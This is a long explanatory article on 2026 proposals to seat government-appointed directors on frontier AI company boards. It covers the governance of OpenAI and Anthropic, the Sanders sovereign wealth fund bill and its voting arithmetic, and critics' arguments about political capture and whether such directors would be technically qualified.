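# Government-appointed directors on AI company boards and whether they are technically qualified

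## Company boards and the proposals for government seats on AI companies

A public director is a company board member chosen by a government or a publicly owned fund. Governments have put such directors on the boards of banks, airlines and oil companies for decades, usually because the state owned shares in them. In 2026 the idea reached frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, under which a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) would take half of each large AI company and send representatives to the boards. Other plans would give the government a smaller share of the company, in some cases without a board seat.

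Much of the argument over these plans is about money and political power. A narrower part is about whether government-appointed directors could make sound decisions about AI, and what they would need to know. Technical qualification here means knowing enough about how engineers build, test and secure AI systems to question what management and engineers report.

### What a board does

A board of directors sits between a company's owners and the people who run it. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the strategy and the largest risks, and checks how the executives carry out what it approved. Management does nearly everything else. At an AI company, executives and staff decide which experiments to run, whom to hire and how to price a model. Most boards meet only a few times a year and work largely from papers that management writes, so a director needs to know enough to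 notice when something is missing from them.

A board's power to dismiss a chief executive can be weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal authority to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Zeff reported in *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* that guidelines OpenAI published after the dispute still let the board overrule Altman on any decision, including the release of an AI system smarter than humans.

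A regulator, by contrast, works from outside the company. It gets its powers from a statute, applies the same rules to every firm in an industry, and can fine a firm or forbid a product. A director can't do any of these things, but sees confidential plans before the company acts on them and votes on who runs it. A director also has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Each director has one vote, so a director on a board of seven needs three others to agree before the board can act.

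Shareholders ordinarily elect directors from a list of candidates that the existing board proposes, with one vote per share. At Intel's annual meeting on May 13, shareholders filled 11 seats, and holders of 79 percent of the chipmaker's five billion shares took part in person or by proxy (Intel, 2026). Most large US companies now elect every director every year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Under the usual voting rules, a majority of the votes can fill every seat, and an owner of a tenth of the shares cannot fill any without allies. Because some shareholders don't vote, an owner may need less than half of the shares to control the election. At Intel's meeting, one holder with 40 percent of all the shares could have outvoted everyone else who took part.

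### Who elects the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Neither company gives its largest investors control of the board.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This power comes from special voting rights that only the Foundation has, not from the size of its stake. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company and Microsoft roughly 27 percent. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, says that the Foundation alone can appoint directors but shares the right to remove them. If so, someone else might remove a director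 but would have no say in the successor.

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and its board chooses its own new members. That board overlaps heavily with the company's. In July 2026, two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the arrangement, Fried, who thinks the present directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. Fried does not expect them to do anything rash soon, but argues that a governance structure has to work over decades, whoever holds the seats.

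The main counterweight is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can veto safety-related decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is an observer on the company's board, which means he attends meetings and sees the papers but cannot vote.

OpenAI's arrangement may still change. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that it was considering a 2027 debut.

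Before Anthropic went public, common shareholders elected two of its seven directors, investors with voting preferred shares elected one, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong. The company announced the close of its public offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust kept its four seats, though one carries an additional approval requirement, and a general shareholder vote now fills the other three.

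Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, describes a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds that share. All the ordinary shares together, including those the public bought in November, carry the remaining 49.9 percent. Amazon and Google own about 28 percent of Anthropic between them, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

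The founders can fill three seats by themselves, and the Trust fills the majority. The trustees hold no financial interest in the company. After notifying a committee of the board, they choose their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the Trust's original design, in which it elected one of five directors at first and was to elect three later.

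The Trust is the closest existing equivalent to an outside body that picks AI directors for the public's sake. In October 2026 it had four members and one vacant seat. The members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. None of the four made a career in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and read the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule it. At the time of the filing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors the Trust had elected, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House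 official Chris Liddell. The Trust, a private body with a public mission, has therefore not chosen mainly AI specialists either.

### Four routes to a government seat

A government can obtain a board seat through ordinary voting shares, a golden share, a statute or a negotiated right.

Buying ordinary voting shares is the most familiar way to gain board seats, but it would not give a government any at Anthropic or OpenAI. A government that bought every ordinary share of Anthropic would have 49.9 percent of the general vote and would lose all three contested seats to the founders. At OpenAI, it could own a larger stake than Microsoft and still be unable to appoint a director. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta hold ordinary board elections, but their founders' high-vote shares give them strong influence over the results. Putting public directors on these companies' boards through share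 ownership would also require a way to change the voting rules.

A golden share gives a government more power than its ownership stake would, such as a veto or the right to appoint directors. The US government has held one in U.S. Steel since 2025. The Trust's stake in Anthropic works in much the same way, although the Trust is a private body. Its shares carry no economic rights but elect most of the board. In principle, a company could issue a similar share to a government without giving up any profits.

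A legislature can pass a statute ordering companies to seat directors chosen by the government. A statute can bind companies that would never agree to this and override their charters, but its drawback is litigation. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional.

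Investors in young companies often negotiate a right to a board seat as a condition of investing, and Anthropic's preferred shareholders used to elect a director under such a right. A government can do the same when a company needs its funds, or it can ask for less, such as a board observer. According to the same briefing, Chinese state investments in AI firms often come with decision-making rights.

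### The Intel stake

Owning part of a company does not by itself give the owner a board seat, as the US government's agreement to buy Intel shares shows. On August 22, 2025, Intel signed an agreement with the Department of Commerce under which the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of the company for about $8.9 billion (Intel, 2025). Intel's announcement described the holding as passive, with no board representation or other governance or information rights (Intel, 2025).

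The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had described the shares as non-voting, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), but they are common stock and do have votes. When Intel's directors stand for election, the government's votes go to the incumbents, whatever officials think of them. The stake is passive because the government has no board seat and, outside the exceptions, cannot use its votes independently.

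A passive stake can still carry influence. OPB reported that some analysts wondered whether companies hoping to please President Trump would order more chips from Intel. Such influence would not appear in board minutes, and it requires neither a government-appointed director nor anyone in government who understands how chips are made.

### The proposals of 2026

Of the year's main proposals, only the Sanders bill plainly calls for board seats. It would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of 50 percent of their equity to a public fund under a seven-member commission. The shares would carry voting rights and board representation. The body managing the fund's shares would select public directors to represent the fund.

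The other plans mostly concern who gets the profits. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) describes a tax payable in shares, which two law professors had proposed earlier. One of them, Jeremy Bearer-Friend, said it would not give the government control. Another option is to copy the Intel deal and trade public funding for shares. The Commerce Department was already doing this in quantum computing, where it agreed in 2026 to give nine companies about $2 billion in grants in return for equity. In April, OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and pay the proceeds to citizens. It also proposed a 5 percent stake for the government, and SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate the shares. Anthropic said it was exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans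 out of taxes on the AI sector and involve no shares.

Trump confirmed in June that the White House was discussing some way to make the public a partner in AI companies. The Congressional Research Service found that the administration had released no details as of July. Reuters lists government representatives on boards among the ideas in circulation, so board seats remain possible, but nobody has published terms that would settle whether such a scheme would include them.

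As of December 2026, no frontier AI company has a director appointed by the US government. Several have directors who used to work for the government. Liddell served in Trump's White House, and Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, sits on OpenAI's board. The Trust chose Liddell and the Foundation chose Nakasone, and neither body answers to the government.

The closest case to a government-appointed director is Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. When the Foundation announced the appointment, Christiano was also a senior technical adviser at the US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. But the Foundation chose Christiano, who is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

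### Knowing enough and being free to act on it

Most arguments about public directors mix two questions. The first is whether a government or a fund would pick people who know enough to follow a safety evaluation or a security report and see what is wrong with it. The second is whether those directors would be free to use what they know. Directors can lack votes or access to information, have a conflicting legal duty, or fear dismissal by the politician who appointed them.

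Christiano's position shows that a director can be technically qualified but limited in what they can do. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later tested frontier models for the government. But the company board seat has no vote, and the two jobs conflict. In the government post, Christiano steps aside from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations, and so cannot do some of the work that made the appointment attractive.

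The Intel stake gives the government even less freedom to act independently. Even if the Commerce Department hired the best chip engineers in the country, it would have no board seat to give them and would usually have to vote as Intel's board recommends.

A fund with half the votes but representatives who know little about AI would have the reverse problem. Its directors could press for almost anything, but they would rely on others for advice on what to press for, most likely the company's managers or the officials who appointed them. Choosing more knowledgeable directors and giving them technical staff might fix this, but neither would protect an expert whom the appointing politician can dismiss over an unwelcome vote.

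## The case for public directors and the Senate bill that would appoint them

Sanders makes the fullest case for public directors in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 New York Times essay. He argues that AI will change how people work and govern themselves, and that systems smarter than humans might one day act on their own with catastrophic results. Yet a handful of billionaires control the technology, he says, and the public has almost no say. He argues that if the public owned half of each company, the government could use its votes and board seats to stop harmful decisions and press for better ones.

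Abdul El-Sayed makes the same complaint. He is a Democrat who won Michigan's open Senate seat in November (Associated Press, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*, 2026). His campaign's AI plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people at a few companies making these decisions.

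This is a fair description of formal power. None of the founders, trustees and foundation directors who fill the board seats at Anthropic and OpenAI answers to voters, however public-spirited they may be.

### Values, facts and timing

Many of the questions Sanders raises are not about engineering. Suppose a company has a model that can do most of a junior accountant's work. Engineers can measure how often it makes mistakes, and economists can estimate how many people will lose their jobs. Neither can work out how many lost jobs cheaper accounting would justify, or whether the company should wait a year so that people can retrain. An engineer has no better claim to answer those questions than a nurse. Sanders wants workers, parents, teachers and artists, as well as scientists, to decide the future of AI.

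If that is right, a public director's main qualification is to represent people whom the company's decisions affect, and technical knowledge matters less than critics suppose. This is probably supporters' best answer to the worry about competence, but it works less well for safety decisions, where people often disagree about the facts, than for decisions where the facts are agreed. Whether a model is safe enough to release depends partly on how much risk the public should bear, which is a question of value. It also depends on whether the company's tests would have detected the danger, which a director without technical knowledge can't judge, however good their values.

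Sanders also argues that the public has already contributed to AI. Companies trained their models on millions of people's books, songs, journalism and conversations, mostly without asking or paying them. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026), a defence of the plan, lists this first among Sanders's three main reasons. But this argument supports giving people money, which a tax or a passive stake could do without public directors. Someone who rejects it can still want public directors, because AI companies would make decisions that affect everyone else even if they had paid for all their training data.

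Worry about private control also doesn't by itself justify board seats. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier agree with Senator Bernie Sanders that a few billionaires should not settle these questions with virtually no democratic input. But they wrote in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that there are better ways to reach the senator's goals than taking company stock. Supporters of public directors therefore need to show that a board seat does something other tools can't.

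Supporters' best argument for public directors is that they can object to a plan before the company has spent the money and promised the product to customers. They could do so when the board discusses next year's spending on training, or a plan to sell AI agents as replacements for office staff. Sanders told reporters that the public needs the ability to "say no" to harmful developments, and that this goes further than anything OpenAI's Sam Altman has advocated, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Altman had met Sanders that month and agreed that the public should have equity in AI companies, but would not support a 50 percent stake, according to *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026).

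Sanders also told reporters that AI companies have "a gun at our heads", because they can spend huge sums to defeat candidates who favour regulation. This could be an argument for ownership. A regulator may need new powers from Congress each time a new problem appears, and the industry can fight each request, whereas a government that held half the votes in a company would keep them without further legislation. But Congress would first have to pass the ownership bill, and the industry could spend the same money to oppose it.

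### El-Sayed's publicly chosen majority

Sanders's bill would give the public half of the shares, and the votes attached to them would determine how many board seats it gets. El-Sayed's campaign plan would instead have the public appoint or elect "50%+1" of the directors at every frontier AI company, which presumably means five on a nine-seat board. The plan would also require these companies to become public benefit corporations, with "first, do no harm" as an operating standard, and would make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up any controlling interests in them.

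If five public directors on a nine-member board voted together, they could dismiss the chief executive, halt a model or approve one without any private director's vote, which four could not do. The private directors also could not outvote them to correct a serious mistake, so it would matter more whether the public directors understood what they were voting on.

The plan sets no standard of knowledge for these directors and does not specify who would appoint them or who would vote in the elections. It could also put off technical candidates, because it bars public directors from going back to work for any major tech company after their service, with no time limit. A retired engineer might accept that, but a mid-career engineer would be giving up most of the best-paid jobs in the field.

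El-Sayed also wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate frontier models before companies deploy them. Public directors could then get test results from someone other than management, and would need less technical knowledge of their own. The plan does not connect the agency and the board seats in this way.

Abdul for Senate cites as precedents Norway's role at the oil company Equinor, state utility commissions that can veto big decisions, and the public-interest directors of the Federal Reserve. The utility commissions regulate companies from outside, so they are a precedent for public control but not for public directors. The Federal Reserve is a closer precedent because its regional banks reserve board seats for people who represent the public. But these banks are part of the central banking system and do not compete to sell a product.

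### Anthropic's remarks on a public fund

The Sanders bill's opening findings list industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund, including Anthropic, which the bill credits with proposing a fund to "shape the sector's behavior". If a leading AI company had asked the government to help steer it, that would strongly support the case for public directors.

The phrase comes from Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), a collection of nine kinds of policy that the company thought worth studying, from training grants to value-added taxes. National wealth funds with stakes in AI appear near the end, among ideas for a future with dramatic job losses. Anthropic wrote that government investment could, in that case, shape the sector's behaviour and spread the wealth more evenly. It did not say whether the government would do this through votes, board seats or the choice of which companies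 to fund. Anthropic also warned that the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions, so "proposed" is too strong a word for what it did.

Anthropic's position in June 2026 was more definite and further from the bill. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes "sovereign wealth models" among the measures the company might support if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, a scenario in which it says it is less certain of the right answers. For milder conditions, the Anthropic (2026) framework recommends personal investment accounts, which policymakers could fund partly with shares in AI companies. Shares spread across millions of accounts would not give any one owner enough votes to elect a director. Anthropic does want the government to have authority to block dangerous deployments, but through regulation.

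The bill's quotations from its other two industry supporters, OpenAI and Elon Musk, don't support the case for board seats either. The OpenAI passage is about giving citizens a stake in economic growth. The Musk passage is about government cheques for people who lose work to AI, and it doesn't mention a fund.

### The companies the bill covers

The text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* takes the form of a tax that companies pay in shares. It applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from one or more of four lines of business:

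- AI data centres, including any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers
- computing infrastructure, meaning chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres or for training and running AI models at scale
- AI services, meaning the development, distribution or sale of a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust every year
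- advanced robotics, meaning machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks with some independence from human control

Anthropic and OpenAI clearly qualify. On a plain reading, large makers of AI chips, such as Nvidia, and many manufacturers of factory robots would too. The definition's only test of importance is receipts, although Sanders describes the targets as the largest AI companies and the term in the tax section is "systemically important".

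Someone who can pick apart the safety evaluation of a language model may know very little about chip manufacturing or industrial robots, so the fund would need people with expertise in all of these fields.

Companies that mix AI with other business would have 90 days to split the two, so that the public would own half of the AI business only. A rule in this part of the bill, which has received little attention, would bar a covered company from sharing any officer or director with an entity that is not a covered AI company. Vas Narasimhan would have to choose between running Novartis and sitting on Anthropic's board. The two bank chiefs on OpenAI's board would face a similar choice, as would the directors who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company.

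The rule has no exception for the fund's own representatives. If "entity" has its ordinary meaning, a university president or the head of a research institute would have to resign before joining an AI company's board. Full-time directors might well do a better job. But many experts who would serve on a board part-time would not leave their institutions to do it.

### Newly issued shares

Each covered company would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the government until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue 100 more, and its existing owners would keep their 100 shares but own half of the company instead of all of it. The bill would override any limit in a company's charter on how many shares it can issue.

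The company would also have to match any later issue of shares. If it gave 10 new shares to employees, it would owe the fund another 10, which would keep the fund at half. The bill has no similar rule for when the number of private shares falls. Companies often buy back their own shares, and buying back even one private share after paying the tax would leave the fund with 100 of 199 shares, a majority. Underpaying the tax could also give the fund a majority, because the bill calculates the penalty using 60 percent instead of 50.

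Sanders estimates that the fund would start with nearly $7 trillion in shares (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year on health care, housing, payments to the public and similar purposes. No payout could require the fund to sell its shares, so it could keep its votes indefinitely.

### Seven commissioners, one with AI experience

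A new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The President would appoint its seven members for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for cause. The President would have to fill each seat from a list drawn up by a congressional leader.

| Seat | Background that the bill requires | Who draws up the list |
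|---|---|---|
| Chair | None specified | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | None specified | Speaker of the House |
| Labour | Representative of labour interests | Senate majority leader |
| Investment | Experience managing a public pension fund, endowment, sovereign wealth fund or similar | Speaker of the House |
| AI | Experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems | Senate majority leader |
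| Privacy | Experience in privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House |
| Security | Representative of public safety or national security interests | Senate majority leader |

For the last five seats, the leader must consult the chair and the senior minority member of a relevant committee, which for the AI seat is the Senate commerce committee. No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party. The majority party in each chamber would write the lists, and the minority would have only a right to be consulted on five seats, though a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, described the lists as bipartisan.

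The lists have no minimum length, so a leader could apparently submit a single name and make the choice for the President. The President has 30 days to nominate someone after receiving a list, but leaders have no deadline for submitting one, so a leader who dislikes the scheme could withhold a list indefinitely. Companies would start issuing shares about 90 days after the bill became law, and for a while the fund might own half of the industry with nobody in place to vote its shares.

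The bill requires one commissioner in seven to know something about AI, but the requirement is loose. An engineer who has trained frontier models would qualify under the words "development, deployment, or governance", but so would a lawyer who has written a company's AI policy or a manager who has installed a chatbot in a call centre. A four-page summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes this as the seat for "AI safety expertise", but the bill itself does not require any. The conflict-of-interest rules would also exclude some strong candidates, since nobody who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years could serve.

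The mix of seats fits the supporters' argument about values, because the commission would represent labour, privacy and public safety, all of which AI companies' decisions affect. It would pursue five goals, which the bill does not rank: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. A model that replaces call-centre workers could help a company's solvency and harm worker welfare, and the commissioners would have to settle that conflict by debate and a vote. One AI specialist among seven is defensible for a body that weighs public interests against one another, but the commissioners would not themselves sit on the companies' boards.

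### "Qualified individuals"

The commission would designate "qualified individuals" to represent the fund on the board of every covered company, but the bill does not define "qualified". The commission would use the fund's votes to elect as many of these individuals as the shares allow.

Five of the seven commissioners need a particular background, and all seven need the Senate's approval. The fund representatives, who would read the safety reports and vote on the company's plans, need neither. Under the bill, the commission could require representatives to have years of experience working on AI systems, or it could count as qualified anyone whom state law allows to be a director, which means almost any adult. The commissioner with AI experience could argue for high standards, but would have only one of the seven votes.

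Supporters could reply that statutes often leave such details to the body that applies them, and that technical requirements in a law go out of date quickly. This reply has some merit, since a definition from 2020 would probably not have mentioned AI agents. But the drafters wrote a short description of relevant experience for the AI commissioner, and they could have used the same words for at least one representative on each board.

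The commission would also need many representatives. If the definition covered 40 companies and the fund won four seats at each, the commission would have to fill 160 seats. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out in a critique of the bill that the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, bars one person from being a director of two competing firms, so the commission could not put the same few experts on several rival boards.

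The bill is inconsistent about whether commissioners can sit on company boards. It bars anyone who serves on a covered company's board from being a commissioner, but it also requires a yearly report on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of such a company. Perhaps an earlier draft put commissioners on the boards, and the drafters didn't update the reporting clause when they changed that.

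Because of this slip, the yearly report would cover nobody if the bill is read literally, and the commission would have no duty to publish what its representatives did in the boardroom. Every quarter it would still have to publish how it voted the fund's shares, but those are votes at shareholder meetings. Sanders promised that the people making these decisions would be "accountable to the public", but the bill as written doesn't provide a way to check this for the fund representatives. The bill would also change their fiduciary duty so that they could put the fund's five goals ahead of profit.

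### How many seats half the shares would win

In the New York Times essay, Sanders promised the government "equal representation on each company's board". The bill does not include those words or specify how shareholders should elect directors, and the result depends heavily on the election method.

Suppose the company that had 100 shares and issued 100 more to the fund has a nine-seat board. Under ordinary voting, each share counts once for each seat. The fund backs nine candidates and the private shareholders back nine others. If everyone votes, all eighteen candidates get 100 votes each and nobody wins. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors normally stay in office until shareholders elect a successor. A tie could therefore leave the old board in place, with no public directors.

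In practice, some shareholders don't vote. In 2026, the holders of about a fifth of Intel's shares didn't. If the owners of 21 of the 100 private shares don't vote, the fund wins all nine seats by 100 votes to 79. Under ordinary voting, the fund could therefore win every seat or none, and one shareholder's absence could decide which.

Cumulative voting would give much steadier results. Each share would carry nine votes, one for each seat, which its owner could put on one candidate or spread among several. The fund and the private shareholders would each have 900 votes. If the fund divided its votes equally among four candidates, each would get 225. To keep one of the four off the board, the private shareholders would need six candidates with more than 225 votes each. That would take more than 1,350 votes, and they have only 900. The fund is therefore sure of four seats but not a fifth, because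 if each side backed five candidates with 180 votes apiece, ten people would tie for nine seats.

More generally, a shareholder who wants to be certain of electing N directors needs more than N × 200/10 shares, where 200 is the number of shares voted and 10 is the number of seats plus one. Electing four directors requires more than 80 shares, and electing five requires more than 100. The fund has exactly 100, so it can be certain of only four. If the owners of 21 private shares don't vote, the 200 falls to 179, electing five directors requires more than 89.5 shares, and the fund can elect a majority of the board.

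Few large US companies use cumulative voting, and a Delaware company has it only if its charter provides for it. Without it, the commission's duty to elect as many representatives as its shares allow might require it to try for all nine seats, far more than equal representation.

Four seats would also fall short of what Sanders wants because the five private directors could approve a model's release over the objections of all four fund representatives. The fund could block a merger or a charter change by itself, since these normally need more than half of the shareholders' votes, but shareholders do not vote on releasing a model. To block a release, the four would have to persuade at least one private director, and a representative who could find a flaw in the safety tests would have a better chance of doing so.

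### Special shares that elect directors

Many technology companies have more than one class of shares, and the bill requires each company to give the fund shares of every class in exact proportion. If the founders hold shares with ten votes each, the fund gets an equal number of ten-vote shares. The founders therefore could not keep control by handing over only ordinary shares.

The rule is harder to apply to a class of shares that exists mainly to choose directors, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust's shares in Anthropic. If these shares count as stock, which is all the definition requires, Anthropic would have to issue the same number to the fund. The Trust and the fund could then tie on all four of the Trust's present seats under ordinary voting, or would get two each under cumulative voting. Either way, the trustees would lose their power to choose a majority of the board, and the bill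 would weaken the one outside body that already picks Anthropic's directors for the public's benefit.

A second copy of the Anthropic founders' single special share would also have to carry 50.1 percent of the general vote, bringing the total for the two shares to an impossible 100.2 percent. The sensible solution is to split the 50.1 percent between them, which would give the fund exactly half of the general vote once its ordinary shares are added. But the bill, which overrides charter limits on issuing shares, has no rule for dividing rights that only one holder can have.

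At OpenAI, the answer depends on how the Foundation's special voting rights are written. If the rights belong to a class of shares, the fund would receive half of that class and could contest every seat. If they belong to the Foundation by name, new shares would not carry them, and the fund could own half of OpenAI without the right to elect any directors. The commission must elect as many representatives as its shares allow, which in that case would be none. El-Sayed's plan avoids this problem because it specifies board seats rather than shares.

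### Where the bill stands

Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on June 18, 2026, without cosponsors, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which tracks the bill, lists one sponsor and no later action. In June, Roll Call wrote that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

Bills that have not passed expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends in early January 2027. El-Sayed, who has endorsed the Sanders plan, joins the Senate at the same time. If Sanders reintroduces the bill, El-Sayed could sponsor it, and the drafters could define "qualified individuals" and choose a voting method.

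## The case against government seats

Opponents of government-appointed directors fall into two camps. The American Action Forum, the R Street Institute (a free-market think tank in Washington) and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, don't want the government to own any part of an AI company. Others would accept government shareholdings or strict regulation but think a board seat is the wrong tool. Neither camp's main argument is that officials know too little about AI.

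### What officials could know

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that the government would pick "winners and losers" where investors now judge ideas on their merits, which is the closest it comes to claiming that public directors would be ignorant. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* adds that AI models routinely take the lead and lose it just as quickly. R Street thinks that success at the frontier depends on fast iteration, competition for talent and tolerance for risk, and that state ownership suppresses all three.

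These points suggest that the risk of a shared mistake is a better argument about knowledge than the complaint that a civil servant can't read a safety evaluation. Nobody, expert or not, knows which line of research will pay off. When separate investors back separate companies, some guess wrong and lose their money while others guess right. A fund that owned half of every company could make the same wrong guess at all of them. Technically qualified representatives would make fewer elementary mistakes, but experts who share an employer and goals might still share a mistake.

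Expertise therefore answers only part of this objection. It does even less against the objections about politics, conflicts of interest and control of information.

### Political aims

The Sanders bill would require fund representatives to advance the commission's goals even when they conflict with the company's financial interests. The American Action Forum expects the effects to spread to the private directors, who may change their votes if they fear government retribution. It also expects companies that want contracts with AI firms to worry less about having the best product than the best relationship with the White House.

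The Trump administration recently used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the think tank R Street. In its essay on the bill, *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, R Street also argues that voters would come to expect regular payments from the fund, so a president facing an election would want the companies to earn enough to cover them, even by unsustainable means.

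A machine-learning researcher who owes a board seat to the government has as much reason as a lawyer to vote the way the government wants, and would be better at justifying that vote on technical grounds.

### Referee and player

The US government already reviews some AI models before companies release them. If it also owned half of those companies, delaying a model would cost it money. Sanders and Schneier, who share the senator's aims but disagree with his method, think such ownership would make corporate influence on the government more likely. If Nvidia doubled in value, the fund's stake in it would too, and they expect the fund's managers to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They believe Norway's climate policy is weaker because the country depends on oil companies that its wealth fund partly owns.

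The American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's seat to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. R Street worries about bailouts because lenders who expect the government to rescue a company check its finances less carefully, which lets managers take bigger risks. Sanders says his fund would not bail out failing firms, but R Street doubts investors would believe this. American mortgage companies such as Fannie Mae sold bonds with a notice that the government did not guarantee them, but the government still rescued the companies.

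R Street makes two predictions that are hard to reconcile. It fears that the government would choke off AI development, and notes that Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on data centres. But it also fears that the government would push companies into reckless growth to pay for the dividend. Different administrations could do each of these things, but both could hardly be the main effect of the same policy. Pressure for growth would be the greater danger to safety, because it would weaken the regulator as well as the company's directors. Appointing better-informed directors wouldn't help, because they would have the same conflict of interest.

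### Control of information

Sacks's objection concerns what AI companies produce. In a June post on X, he wrote that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should fear a central government AI more, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Sacks predicted that such a system would "curate reality" and could rewrite history and enforce ideological conformity. R Street argues in more measured terms that slow broadband makes a country somewhat less efficient, but people increasingly form their beliefs from what AI models tell them.

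Expert appointees would make this danger worse, because a director who knows how training shapes a model's answers can specify what to change and check that staff have done it, while one who doesn't can only ask for friendlier answers. Even so, a board seat is a clumsy way to bias a model, since one public director would need to persuade other directors and then rely on employees to keep quiet. A private owner with firm control of a company could do it more easily, so supporters of the bill can fairly say that Sacks's warning also applies to the present arrangement.

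Foreign customers might react badly whatever the directors did. Many Europeans already worry about privacy, or that the US government could cut off their access to ChatGPT. They would probably worry more if it owned part of OpenAI, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026).

### The price of new capital

R Street also argues that the bill would tax gross receipts and so take money that unprofitable companies need for research. R Street misreads the bill here. Receipts only determine which companies qualify, and those companies pay the tax in new shares, not cash.

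A related objection does hold, because the fund would keep its half whenever a company issued more shares. Suppose a company worth $200 billion raises $20 billion from new investors and is then worth $220 billion. The new investors own $20 billion, the fund's half rises from $100 billion to $110 billion, and the older private shareholders' part falls from $100 billion to $90 billion. Those shareholders lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raises, which is a strong reason to borrow instead or raise less. This is a serious problem for an industry that needs so much capital, but it comes from the size and terms of the stake and would exist even with no public directors.

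### Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault

R Street cites three European cases as evidence that state ownership brings stagnation, cronyism and decline. The cases are more useful for distinguishing problems caused by ignorance from those caused by political interest than for proving that claim.

Germany began selling Deutsche Telekom to private investors in 1996 but has kept a substantial stake. R Street argues that the company, secure in the state's backing, lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network while Scandinavia moved ahead in broadband. R Street also says that Deutsche Telekom had plenty of engineering talent, so by its account, a lack of technical expertise did not cause Germany to fall behind.

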